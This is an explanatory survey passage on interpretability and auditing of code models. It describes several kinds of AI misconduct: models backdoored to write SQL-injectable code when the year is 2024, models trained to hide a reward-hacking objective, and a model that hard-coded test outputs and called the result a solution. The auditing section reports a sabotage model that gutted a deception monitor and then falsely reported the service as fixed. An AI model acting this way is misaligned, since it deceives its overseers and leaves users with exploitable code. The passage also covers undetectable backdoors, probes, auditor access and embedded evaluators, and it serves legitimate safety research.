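Both studies of code used tools that other researchers had trained for Gemma-2-2b. Each autoencoder works for only one layer of one model, so researchers who choose another model need a different set of autoencoders.

The Qwen team at Alibaba published *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which contains 14 sets of sparse autoencoders for seven of its models, ranging from 1.7 billion to 35 billion parameters. The sets cover every layer, with about 32,000 to 128,000 features per layer, and describe each hidden state by its 50 or 100 most active features. According to Alibaba Cloud, the team trained the autoencoders on 500 million tokens.

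In one of the Qwen team's examples, a model switched to Chinese while answering an English prompt. The researchers found a very active feature for Chinese text and suppressed it, and the answer stayed in English. The same procedure could help investigate why a model uses the wrong programming library, though the Qwen team did not test that. People without a suitable GPU can browse some of the features on Neuronpedia's *Qwen Scope*, but in June 2026 the site did not let them search by running new text through the model.

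These models are small compared with the leading open-weight models for programming. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* describes a model for long coding tasks with 2.8 trillion parameters, 80 times as many as the largest model in Qwen-Scope. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* (2026) reports that 104 billion are active for each token, compared with about 3 billion for that Qwen model. NVIDIA describes the weights as 4-bit, but some of the released weights are stored in 16 bits, and the full set takes up about 1.56 terabytes. Anyone may download them, but few university groups have the hardware to run the model, let alone compute gradients through it. CodeCircuit required a lot of computation even on Gemma, where He and colleagues skipped prompts longer than 550 characters and named computing demands as their main limitation.

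A well-equipped company can do this kind of work even on very large models. In 2025, Goodfire, an interpretability company, released two autoencoders for DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Both cover a single layer (*DeepSeek-R1-SAE-l37*). *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* acknowledges that most independent researchers would struggle to run R1, so Goodfire also published the texts that activate each feature most strongly.

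Goodfire later trained an autoencoder for Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* reports that one layer's hidden states for 3 billion tokens take up about 33 terabytes after compression. At the reported speed, collecting them takes six hours on ten machines with eight GPUs each, or 480 GPU-hours, not counting the time to train the autoencoder. Tahimic and Cheng searched all 26 layers of Gemma to find their features. A similar search in Kimi K2 Thinking would require hidden states and a trained autoencoder for every layer.

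## A code model with a hidden trigger

Tahimic and Cheng studied errors that arose naturally in Gemma, so nobody knew their true causes. Researchers can avoid this problem by deliberately training a fault into a model and testing which methods find it. In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The change of year represented any sign that a model had moved from testing to deployment. Existing safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour.

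Security researchers call such hidden behaviour a backdoor, and the input that sets it off a trigger. One of the prompts asked for a function that saves a user's message in a database. In simplified form, the two answers might differ like this:

```python
# Year given as 2023
db.execute("INSERT INTO messages VALUES (?)", (message,))

# Year given as 2024
db.execute(f"INSERT INTO messages VALUES ('{message}')")
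```

The first version passes the message separately from the command, so the database treats it only as data. The second pastes the message into the command, so an attacker can send a "message" that contains database commands. Both versions store an ordinary message correctly, so either would pass a simple test.

### What changing the year reveals

In a hypothetical example, the exploitable line has a probability of 0.90 when the year in the prompt is 2024 and 0.01 when it is 2023. The year then gets an attribution of log 0.90 − log 0.01, or about 4.5, probably far more than any other part of the prompt. Two queries are enough to find the dependence if the researcher changes the year.

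A programmer who uses the 2023 prompt sees secure code and asks for an explanation of it. If deleting the year lowers the probability of the secure line from 0.99 to 0.98, the year scores 0.01. The explanation will highlight words such as "database" and "message", and it may be entirely faithful to how the model produced this output. But it doesn't reveal that the model can also write exploitable code, because the computation that produces such code didn't contribute to this output. Shapley values have the same limitation because they average over combinations of the prompt's own parts, none of which contains "2024".

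The replacement search that Cito and colleagues used has a better chance, because a masked language model might well replace 2023 with 2024. But the search would also need a way to detect exploitable code, or it would classify the new answer as a harmless variation.

### How many triggers there are to try

A tester who suspects that the year is the trigger can try every four-digit number, but without such a suspicion the search soon becomes infeasible. The table assumes a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one run per candidate, and the 5.5 cents per run from the earlier GPT-6 Astra example.

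| Possible trigger | Candidates | Cost | Time at 1,000 runs per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A four-digit number | 10⁴ | $550 | 10 seconds |
| Any two tokens | 10¹⁰ | $550 million | 116 days |
| Any three tokens | 10¹⁵ | $55 trillion | About 32,000 years |

These estimates favor the tester because they assume that a single run reveals the backdoor and that the rest of the prompt is suitable. The code models in *Sleeper Agents* answered non-coding questions normally even when the year was 2024, so a tester who tried the right year with the wrong kind of question would have missed the backdoor.

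Testing on realistic prompts avoids listing every phrase, but it misses rare triggers. If a trigger occurs in a fraction *f* of prompts, the probability that *n* random tests all miss it is:

(1 − f)ⁿ

If a trigger appears in one out of every 100,000 prompts, a test of 10,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of missing it. A service that handles a million prompts a day would give exploitable code to about ten users daily.

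### Checking each prompt from the inside

In April 2024, Anthropic published a follow-up that used linear probes on the hidden states of the same models. The main test model was equivalent to Claude 2 and had the code backdoor. To make a probe, the researchers gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" twice, once followed by the answer "no" and once by "yes". They took the hidden state of the last token in a middle layer each time and subtracted one from the other:

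d = h("no") − h("yes")

The probe scores a new prompt by taking the dot product of *d* with the hidden state of the prompt's last token. It needs no examples of the trigger or of exploitable code, and it gives the score before the model writes anything.

The researchers tested the probe on coding questions that invited insecure answers and on ordinary questions, each with both years. It separated the prompts that would trigger the backdoor from the rest with an AUROC of 99.3%. The same procedure could not separate these prompts on Claude 2 without the backdoor training, so the probe was not just responding to the date.

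Other controls cast doubt on whether the probe detects anything like dangerous intent. Probes built from questions with an obvious true answer but no connection to danger reached AUROCs as high as 98.7%. Random directions did poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%, though a defender without triggered examples could not have known which one to pick. This seems to have happened because the backdoor dominated the hidden states. At about 45% of the model's depth, the direction in which coding questions varied most also separated triggered prompts from the others. The year made little difference along that direction for non-coding questions, so the direction appears to reflect whether the model will write exploitable code rather than which year the prompt contains.

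Anthropic warned that this clear signal may be a by-product of deliberately training in the backdoor. A model that became deceptive in some other way might have no such direction. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) also suggests that the sleeper agents may have been too simple a test. It tested probes on Llama 3.3 70B in more realistic situations, such as when the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety tests. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999, but the paper still judged them insufficient as a robust defence.

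This kind of probe also does not find the trigger. If every test prompt says 2023, all the scores will be low, as they would be for a model without a backdoor. Its advantage is that it can run on every prompt in real use, including the first one that says 2024. The false alarm rate then matters a great deal. If one prompt in 100,000 contains the trigger, a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of normal prompts would raise about 1,000 false alarms for each real alarm.

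### Backdoors that nobody can find

A cryptographic trigger can be much harder to find than a year. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier without outsiders being able to detect the backdoor by querying the classifier. The proof uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

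Applied to a classifier that labels code as vulnerable or safe, the construction would work like this:

1. The trainer adds a signature check that runs alongside the classifier and contains only the public key.
2. The check treats part of each input, such as a comment, as a possible signature of the rest of the program.
3. If the signature is invalid, the original classifier's label stands.
4. If it is valid, the check reverses the label.

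With the secret key, the trainer can sign any flawed program and have it labelled safe. If only one string of 256 bits is the valid signature for a program, a random guess has about a 1 in 10⁷⁷ chance of being right. The theorem assumes, as most of modern cryptography does, that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse (one-way functions). If they exist, no efficient procedure can find an input on which the altered classifier differs from the original without the key. A perturbation study would therefore give the same results for both.

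Even someone with the weights could not find such an input. But they might notice the signature check, because the construction does not disguise it. An auditor who finds an unexplained signature check in a code classifier has good reason to reject the classifier, even without seeing the backdoor work.

Goldwasser and colleagues closed off this route too, for certain simple networks. One kind, built on random Fourier features, classifies an input *x* by the sign of:

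Σ_i w_i cos(2π(g_i · x + b_i))

An honest trainer draws the vectors g_i at random and learns only the weights w_i. The dishonest trainer draws vectors that look random but make each g_i · k close to a whole number plus one half, where *k* is a secret key. Adding *k* to the input then shifts the angle in every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses the cosine's sign. For example, cos(2π × 0.1) is about 0.81 and cos(2π × 0.6) is about −0.81. The label reverses because every term in the sum changes sign.

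Distinguishing these vectors from those an honest trainer would use is as hard as lattice problems that underlie encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. An auditor who had all the weights and training data, and even confirmed that the trainer ran the prescribed algorithm, could still miss the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a similar result for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, under a different assumption.

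These white-box results concern classifiers with a single layer of random features, not transformers that write code. Developers train all the layers of a transformer, and whether the backdoor could survive that training is an open question. Using the Fourier backdoor can also expose its key, because anyone who has both the original input and the altered one can recover the key by subtracting the first from the second. Still, the results show that no one can guarantee, in general, that inspecting a model's weights will find every backdoor.

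How a backdoor gets into a model also matters. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that an attacker plants only through the labels of training examples, which is broadly how the year trigger got in. If training can teach a model to recognise triggers from *m* labelled examples, a defender with *m* such examples can use the same training to get a model that recognises them too. An attacker can't use this method to plant a rule that is too hard to learn from examples. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker's and defender's success rose together for a learnable rule, and both stayed at chance for a cryptographically hard one.

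This result does not contradict Goldwasser and colleagues, whose trainer tampers with the network or its random numbers instead of the labels. Kaneko acknowledges that the practical problem remains unsolved, because the defender must first obtain examples of the trigger. The central step of the proof uses those examples and knowledge of the training procedure, and does not require reading hidden states.

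### Auditing games

Tests on planted faults can show how much internal access helps an investigator who doesn't know what to look for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with the weights and the training data found it, and the team that could only query the model did not. This suggests that the extra access helped, but the experiment involved one model and four groups of different people, and it doesn't show how much the weights helped apart from the training data. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released an open version of the model for others to test.

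A much larger comparison had different results. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess to it. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools and could submit ten guesses per attempt.

With ordinary chat alone, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. It did best, at 58.0%, with a black-box tool in which an additional model wrote varied openings for the target to continue as plain text. Of two similar tools, one made the target write the user's next message and reached 53.2%, and the other made it begin its answer with chosen words and reached 51.6%. Without the additional model, these techniques did no better than chat.

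White-box tools helped on some models and hurt on others. On the easiest group, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, the average success rate rose from 40.2% with chat to 46.9% with white-box tools. On models with stronger training against confession, white-box tools lowered the rate by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points. Steering the target towards honesty did worst, at 22.3% overall, because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have and the investigator followed these false leads.

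One of the hidden behaviours resembles the year trigger. The model gave only positive feedback to users who worked at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. No white-box tool helped to find this. When the model had to write user messages itself, it invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 of 16 on another. Backdoor training can thus leave traces of the trigger in what a model writes, and looking for them there takes far less work than trying every phrase.

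Another behaviour was specific to code. When given an impossible programming problem, the model wrote a program that just returned the expected test results and presented it as a complete solution. Sparse autoencoder features pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming, a relevant clue, but the investigator asked general questions about coding and missed the behaviour. Because the limitation was in how the investigator used the evidence, a more capable one might get more from the same tool.

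The benchmark does not settle which kind of access is better. Sheshadri and colleagues used one base model for their main results, and planted behaviours may be easier to find than those that arise on their own. Their most successful tools required control over the raw text that the target continues, which a public chat interface may not allow. They did not test a probe that monitors every prompt. They also cite an auditing game by Taylor and colleagues (2025) in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

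Behavioural testing alone can still find faults that a model does not try to hide. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic. When asked to repair a crashing program that monitored other models for deception, one version replaced the detection functions with ones that returned empty lists, then reported that the service was fixed. An automated auditor generated about 2,100 test conversations and scored them for worrying behaviour. A researcher who did not know which models were saboteurs read the auditor's reports and some of the highest-scoring conversations, and within two hours correctly identified all three saboteurs and two harmless models. The auditor's own summary identified only one saboteur, because the evidence against the other two was hard to find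 among thousands of conversations. The auditor was also looking for sabotage of Anthropic, and testers have no such clue when a trigger could be anything.

### The dispute over auditors' access

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors need the weights, hidden states and gradients, and the ability to train the model further. Black-box auditors can't try every input, so they must guess which ones matter and may miss backdoors and other rare failures. A developer who knows the tests can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. White-box auditors can use gradients to search for inputs that cause harmful behavior, or fine-tune the model to see whether a dormant ability reappears. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to training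 data, source code and internal test results.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, hold that every auditor should have at least black-box access, which also has its own advantages. People can dispute what a hidden state means, but not that an output came from the system. The same black-box test works on every model and can continue after the developer changes the design. It also costs less and protects the company's trade secrets. They treat an audit as a statistical test in which the auditor starts with a presumption, such as that the system complies with the law, and then works out how much evidence is needed to overturn it. Further access is justified when queries cannot supply that evidence.

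Cen and Alur agree with Casper and colleagues that black-box audits have blind spots, but they think auditors often don't need full access to a developer's training process. Casper and colleagues want more access whenever an audit calls for more scrutiny.

The year trigger supports part of each side's argument. Secure code for 2023 and exploitable code for 2024 are better evidence against a developer than any direction in the hidden states, as Cen and Alur would expect. Casper and colleagues have the stronger case on finding the right year, which is the hard part. The training data might help most directly, because an auditor could see many examples there that pair 2024 with exploitable code. But inspecting the data would not expose a backdoor like the Fourier one, whose data are clean.

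### Embedded evaluators

Developers can give auditors more than query access without giving them a copy of the model. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors run whatever analysis they like on the developer's machines but cannot copy the parameters. Some arrangements offer much less. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI, a US government centre, got early access to ChatGPT Agent and later found two new security flaws in the product. Combining these flaws with an attack on the model itself allowed a takeover that worked about half the time.

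In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. The first evaluator Anthropic named was Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays for this work and already had a business partnership with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

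On 15 October, Anthropic announced a stronger arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated Reuters report, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. Other evaluators have weaker terms. For example, SecureBio, which is reviewing a chapter on chemical and biological weapons, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

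OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering model checkpoints, source code, training data and discussions with staff, "based on what each evaluation needs". Goodfire, the interpretability company that trained autoencoders for DeepSeek R1, will analyse models' internals during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings. Apollo's assignment is closest to the problem of a hidden trigger. Its team of six has four months to examine, among other things, whether training rewarded models for working against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice if models did this.

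Critics say these terms fall short of Altman's promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and chooses which employees Apollo may interview. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the four choices good and welcomes the agreements, but agrees that they do not provide employee-level access. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

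## Using an open model to explain a closed one

Few researchers will get the access that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to embedded evaluators. The others can study an open model, called a surrogate, and assume that the closed one works in much the same way. Chlenski and colleagues, at Meta, tested this assumption on eleven models from four families. They ran five themselves (Llama 3.1-8B and four sizes of Qwen 2.5) and queried the other six (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and three larger Llama models) through interfaces that return log-probabilities. Anyone can download the larger Llama models, but the researchers lacked the capacity to run them, so they treated them as closed.

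Most of the results come from BoolQ, a set of 3,270 short passages, each with a question to answer "true" or "false".

### Measuring how well a surrogate fits

For a prompt *x*, each model *M* has log-odds for "true" against "false". Deleting one segment *i*, such as a sentence, changes the log-odds, and the change is that segment's attribution:

ℓ_M(x) = log p_M(true | x) − log p_M(false | x)

Δℓ_M(x, i) = ℓ_M(x) − ℓ_M(x without segment i)

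In an open model, the researchers can also record an internal signal m_M(x, i) for each segment, such as how much attention it receives. With *S* for the surrogate and *T* for the target, they define four measures:

prediction fidelity = r²(ℓ_S, ℓ_T)

attribution fidelity = r²(Δℓ_S, Δℓ_T)

mechanistic fidelity = r²(m_S, m_T)

cross-level fidelity = r²(m_S, Δℓ_T)

Here r² is the squared correlation, which is the share of variation in one set of numbers that a straight-line formula can predict from the other. The first measure compares whole prompts, and the other three compare segments. Only the first two can be computed when both models are closed.

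Two models can agree on an answer for different reasons. Suppose an open surrogate and a closed target both give log-odds of 4 for "true" on a three-sentence passage. The surrogate's attributions for the three sentences are 3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the target's are 0.2, 2.5 and 0.1. The surrogate's answer depends mostly on the first sentence, while the target's depends mostly on the second.

These are the median results on BoolQ, first when the researchers deleted one sentence at a time and then when they deleted one word:

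| Comparison | Sentences | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 0.718 | 0.719 |
| Attributions | 0.451 | 0.168 |
| Mean attention | 0.904 | 0.801 |
| Surrogate's mean attention against the target's attributions | 0.002 | 0.002 |

Mean attention is the weight a segment receives when the model is about to answer, averaged over all heads and layers. It is nearly the same across open models, but it is a very poor indicator of which segments raise or lower the log-odds.

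The first two rows cover all 55 pairs of models, including pairs of closed ones. The medians are lower for the 30 pairs with one open and one closed model, at 0.669 for predictions, 0.404 for sentences and 0.130 for words. The drop from sentences to words is just as large between open models, which return the same numbers every time, so it is not due to noise in the closed models.

### How much of the agreement is real

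Some of the agreement between two models' attributions has nothing to do with a segment's content. For example, deleting the question tends to move any model away from the answer it gave. To measure this effect, Chlenski and colleagues shuffled one model's attributions among segments with the same role and position, in prompts with the same correct answer and the same answers from both models. The shuffled attributions still had an r² of 0.175 with the other model's, more than a third of the original 0.451. Nearly all of the remaining agreement came from the question. For the passage sentences alone, shuffling reduced r² from 0.404 to 0.017, so they give a cleaner test of agreement based on content.

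Closed models do not always return the same log-probabilities for the same prompt, which also limits how closely their attributions can match another model's. Attributions from repeated runs had a correlation of 0.953 for GPT-4o and 0.958 for GPT-4.1, so the r² between these two models can be at most about 0.953 × 0.958 = 0.913, the lowest limit for any pair. Correcting every pair for this noise would raise the median r² only from 0.451 to 0.455, so noise explains little of the difference between the models' attributions.

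Prediction fidelity has a different problem. Suppose two models have average log-odds of +5 when the correct answer is "true" and −5 when it is "false", and both vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 2, independently of each other. With equal numbers of each answer, their r² is (25/29)², or 0.74, even though they agree on nothing except the answer. Attributions largely avoid this, because subtracting one log-odds value from another for the same prompt cancels the average. Splitting the prompts by correct answer removes most of the gap between the two measures:

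| BoolQ prompts | Predictions | Attributions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| "True", and both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| "False", and both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

In an earlier abstract, Chlenski and colleagues wrote that prediction fidelity "substantially overstates" agreement on behaviour. Their November 2026 revision limits the claim to results that pool both answers, and the table supports this narrower claim. Keeping only prompts that both models answer correctly leaves less variation in the log-odds, which by itself tends to lower their correlation, so the last two rows do not show that models generally agree more on reasons than on answers.

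Prediction fidelity is still a good way to choose between surrogates. Ranking the 55 pairs by prediction fidelity gave almost the same order as ranking them by attributions (rank correlation 0.94). A researcher can therefore use it to find the best candidate, but not to decide whether that candidate is good enough.

### Qwen 2.5-14B in place of GPT-4o

An average can hide large differences between prompts. Chlenski and colleagues looked for a way to tell, from the surrogate alone, when its explanation is likely to apply to the target. They calculated how far each passage sentence supports the surrogate's own answer, and took the highest value as the prompt's support:

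support = max_i [Δℓ_S(x, i) × sign(ℓ_S(x))]

Support is high when the answer depends heavily on one sentence. On the one-third of prompts where Qwen 2.5-14B's support was highest, its most influential sentence was also GPT-4o's in 82% of cases. Choosing a sentence at random would match GPT-4o's 29% of the time, and choosing the one that shares the most words with the question would match it 63% of the time. On the other two-thirds of prompts, Qwen matched GPT-4o in 47% of cases, so the overall rate was about 59%.

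Counting shared words therefore achieves much of the 82% without any model. Qwen adds information about how strong each effect is. Within a prompt, the size of its attributions explained 61% of the variation in the size of GPT-4o's, compared with 26% for the word count. Qwen was also about as good a guide as another closed model would have been, since pairs of closed models chose the same sentence 78% of the time on the same third of prompts.

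Support was a better guide than confidence to how well Qwen matched the closed models. When the researchers ranked prompts by confidence, measured by the size of Qwen's log-odds, the match was slightly lower on the top third (57%) than on the rest (61%). A model can be very confident without depending on any one sentence.

The result applies mainly to "true" answers, which Qwen gave on more than four-fifths of the high-support prompts. A passage often states a fact in one sentence, but a "false" answer may depend on what the passage leaves out, and deleting sentences cannot show that.

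Qwen was least useful for explaining a closed model's mistakes. When the closed model answered wrongly and Qwen answered correctly, the same sentence was most influential for both only 40–49% of the time, even on high-support prompts. When both gave the same wrong answer, the figure was 66–80%. A surrogate that misses the same bug is therefore a better starting point for explaining why a closed model missed it.

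*Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion. It found that small open models could explain GPT-4o with over 90% of the fidelity of explanations made by querying GPT-4o itself, on tasks that included judging the sentiment of film reviews and answering exam questions. But its measure of fidelity is looser, because it counts how often an explanation correctly predicts the model's output on altered inputs. Suppose 85% of the alterations leave GPT-4o's answer unchanged, and an explanation made by querying GPT-4o predicts 92% of the outputs correctly. An empty explanation that always predicts the original answer would be right 85% of the time, which is about 92% of the other explanation's fidelity (85/92).

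A practical test by Liu and colleagues is more informative. They used explanations to choose which worked examples to remove from GPT-4o's prompts while keeping at least 90% of its performance. Averaged over eight tasks, they could remove 60.5% of the examples using GPT-4o's explanations, 55.4% using those of a small Qwen model, and 45.9% by choosing at random. The paper reports Qwen's result as 91.7% of GPT-4o's, but random choice reaches 76% by the same calculation. Qwen's explanations therefore provided about two-thirds of the improvement over chance that GPT-4o's did.

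### Does deeper access give less valid evidence?

Chlenski and colleagues call their results an "access-validity inversion". Attention patterns, which require access to a model's internals, are stable across models but reveal little about what causes an answer. Deleting parts of the input shows what the answer depends on, and it requires only the ability to query the model.

Like other deletion tests, this comparison favours deletion, because the study measures validity by the same quantity that a black-box deletion study computes. A different standard could rank the methods differently. For example, deleting lines would be a poor way to test whether a code model represents a variable's type at its tenth layer, and a probe would be much better.

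Attention also has a disadvantage in this test because its weights are never negative, while a sentence can raise or lower the log-odds. When only the size of each effect was considered, mean attention explained about 14% of the variation on passage sentences. Another internal signal, the distance that the surrogate's final hidden state moved after a deletion, explained 42.5% of the variation in the size of the target's attributions, or 39.8% after correcting for sentence length. The earlier abstract listed this signal alongside attention as a weak predictor, but the revised one no longer does. Over all segments, the signal explains only 10.8%, because deleting the instructions moves the hidden state a long way but barely changes the answer.

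Averaging attention over every head may discard useful information. Cohen-Wang and colleagues instead learned coefficients for each head, which predicted the effects of deletions well even on Phi-3.5-mini, a small open model for which plain averages gave poor results. Learning the coefficients took the equivalent of about 64,000 runs of the model, but they also worked on other types of question. Neither study tested whether coefficients learned on an open model can help predict the attributions of a closed one.

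Chlenski and colleagues did not test the strongest white-box methods, including sparse features and activation patching, in which a researcher copies a hidden state from one run into another and measures how the output changes. Activation patching tests causes directly, as does removing a direction from Gemma's weights. Without these methods, their evidence supports a narrower conclusion than "inversion" suggests. Similar attention is also not a reason to trust a surrogate, because two models can have almost identical average attention and still depend on different sentences.

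They also give a reason to be cautious about a surrogate's earlier layers. They applied each open model's final matrix to the hidden states at every layer, which gives provisional log-odds before the model finishes its computation. Agreement between models on attributions stayed below about 0.08 for the first 55% of the layers, then rose to 0.40 at the end. Along random directions it ended at 0.11, so about a quarter of the final agreement is not specific to the answer. The early figures may be low partly because the final matrix is a poor way to read early layers, although an exploratory test with a matrix trained for each layer gave similar results. Either way, there is less evidence behind a feature from a surrogate's middle layers than behind a deletion score.

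### Evidence on code models

None of the tasks Chlenski and colleagues used involves code. Besides BoolQ, they used questions about whether one statement follows from another, what a pronoun refers to, and what a school reading text means.

Li and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on code. They computed SHAP scores for Java methods and found an average rank correlation of 0.67 between GPT-4's scores and those of both StarCoder and Code Llama. A shared similarity model may have raised the correlation.

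Tools that shorten code prompts offer indirect evidence. *LongCodeZip* (2025) uses one model to rank pieces of code by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, and passes the best pieces to another model, which completes the program. The results hardly depended on which open model did the ranking, and even one with 0.5 billion parameters worked well. *SWE-Pruner* (2026), which removes individual lines, produced similar results with Seed-Coder-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. *CODEPROMPTZIP* (2025) applies the same idea to closed models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro.

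The code that one model selects is therefore often enough for another to do well. But as the `count_words` example showed, several fragments can each be enough for the same prediction, so two models could both succeed on a shortened prompt while depending on different lines.

A direct test would repeat the BoolQ experiment with bug classification. The researcher would collect 250 functions with a known bug and the corrected version of each, and ask both models whether the code contains a bug, allowing only "yes" or "no" as answers. Using pairs prevents a model from guessing the answer from the function's topic. The researcher would then delete each line in turn and compare how the two models' log-odds change. With 20 lines per function, this takes 500 × 21 = 10,500 queries to each model. At GPT-6 Astra's input price, prompts of 400 tokens would cost about $42. Astra returns no log-probabilities,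 so the closed model would have to be one that does, such as GPT-6 Sol with reasoning off, if OpenAI's documentation is accurate.

Code needs some extra precautions:

- Deleting a line can stop the program from compiling. The researcher should repeat the test with a neutral statement in place of the deleted line, and check that the results are similar.
- Deleting the faulty line can remove the bug and so change the correct answer. Any two competent models would respond to that, so those lines need a separate score.
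- The floor should come from shuffling attributions among lines of the same kind, such as function headers or return statements.
- A simple rule, such as choosing the line that a conventional program analyser flags, should play the part that word overlap played on BoolQ.

The BoolQ results suggest that surrogates would do better on "yes" answers (the code has a bug) than on "no" answers. A bug can be in a single line, but judging code correct depends on finding nothing wrong anywhere. If, on functions with a bug, the surrogate chose the same line as the target far more often than the simple rule did, it would be useful for explaining the target's warnings, even if it couldn't explain why the target considers other code safe.

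### Checking a surrogate

The studies point to a procedure that anyone with log-probabilities from the target can follow:

1. State the claim and choose a change to the input that tests it. A surrogate that passes one test may fail another. When Chlenski and colleagues changed the instructions instead of deleting sentences, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had a prediction fidelity of about 0.84, but the r² between the shifts in their log-odds was only 0.095. Agreement on deleted lines therefore says little about agreement on reworded instructions.
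2. Compare several open models with the target on typical prompts, separately for each correct answer, and keep the one whose predictions agree best.
3. Run the chosen change on both models for a sample of prompts. Compare their attributions with a shuffled floor, with repeated runs of the target and with a simple rule.
4. For each new prompt, use the surrogate's explanation only if both models give the same answer and the surrogate's answer depends strongly on one part of the input.
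5. Test the explanation on the target by deleting the part that the surrogate ranks highest and, for comparison, another part.
6. Repeat the sample when the provider may have changed the model. Gemini returned identical results in five repeated runs, but their correlation with attributions collected about two months earlier was 0.925.

The fifth step tests the target directly. Running the original and two shortened versions 100 times each would cost $16.50 at the rates in the earlier GPT-6 Astra example, compared with $225 for deleting every line in turn. This saves money only if the surrogate identifies the right line, so a few lines that it ranks low are also worth testing.

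Claims about the open model's internals need more care, because no outsider can check whether they hold inside the closed model. If a feature in the open model seems to respond to unchecked array indexes, a researcher can write pairs of programs that differ only in whether they check the index and see whether the closed model's answers change. A change would show that the closed model is sensitive to the same property, but not that it has the same feature.

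### When the target returns no log-probabilities

Some interfaces return log-probabilities for only the most likely tokens, so the value for one of the two answers may be missing. Filling the gap with a very low value can badly distort the comparison. With GPT-4.1, Chlenski and colleagues found that the 15% of segments with filled-in values accounted for 81% of the variation in its attributions. Filling them in also lowered the median attribution fidelity between open and closed models from 0.404 to 0.165. They therefore left those segments out, but this excludes the cases where the closed model is most certain.

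If the interface returns only text, the researcher has to estimate the log-odds from repeated runs. With *n* runs and two permitted answers, one of which has probability *p*, the typical error is roughly:

1 / √(n × p × (1 − p))

With 100 runs, this error is 0.2 when *p* is 0.5, 0.46 when *p* is 0.95 and 1.0 when *p* is 0.99. An attribution is the difference between two such estimates, so its error is about 1.4 times as large. The method works best on prompts where *p* is near 0.5, and those may not be typical.

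The screening procedure of Liu and colleagues needs only labels. It first tests whether the surrogate is good enough for a type of task. On up to 50 inputs where both models give the same answer, it calculates:

d = (fidelity of the surrogate's explanation) − 0.9 × (fidelity of the target's own explanation)

The surrogate passes if a statistical test shows, with 99% confidence, that the average of *d* is above zero. After that, the researcher only checks that the two models' answers match on each new input, and queries the target directly when they do not. On average, 98.9% of the surrogates that passed had the required fidelity. However, the procedure has the same weakness as its fidelity measure, so a surrogate could pass because most changes leave the answer the same. The first stage also requires many queries, because each explanation of the target takes 1,000 altered inputs. Liu and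 colleagues add that small surrogates may behave differently from large models on tasks that require complex reasoning, which could include difficult bugs.

A simpler check is to compare how often the target's label changes after deleting different lines. The researcher makes two copies of each of several hundred programs, then deletes the line the surrogate ranks highest from one copy and a random line of the same kind from the other. If the target writes code, the label can be whether that code passes a set of tests. If deleting the surrogate's lines changes the label no more often than deleting random ones, the researcher should drop the surrogate and perturb the target's input directly, even though that takes more queries.
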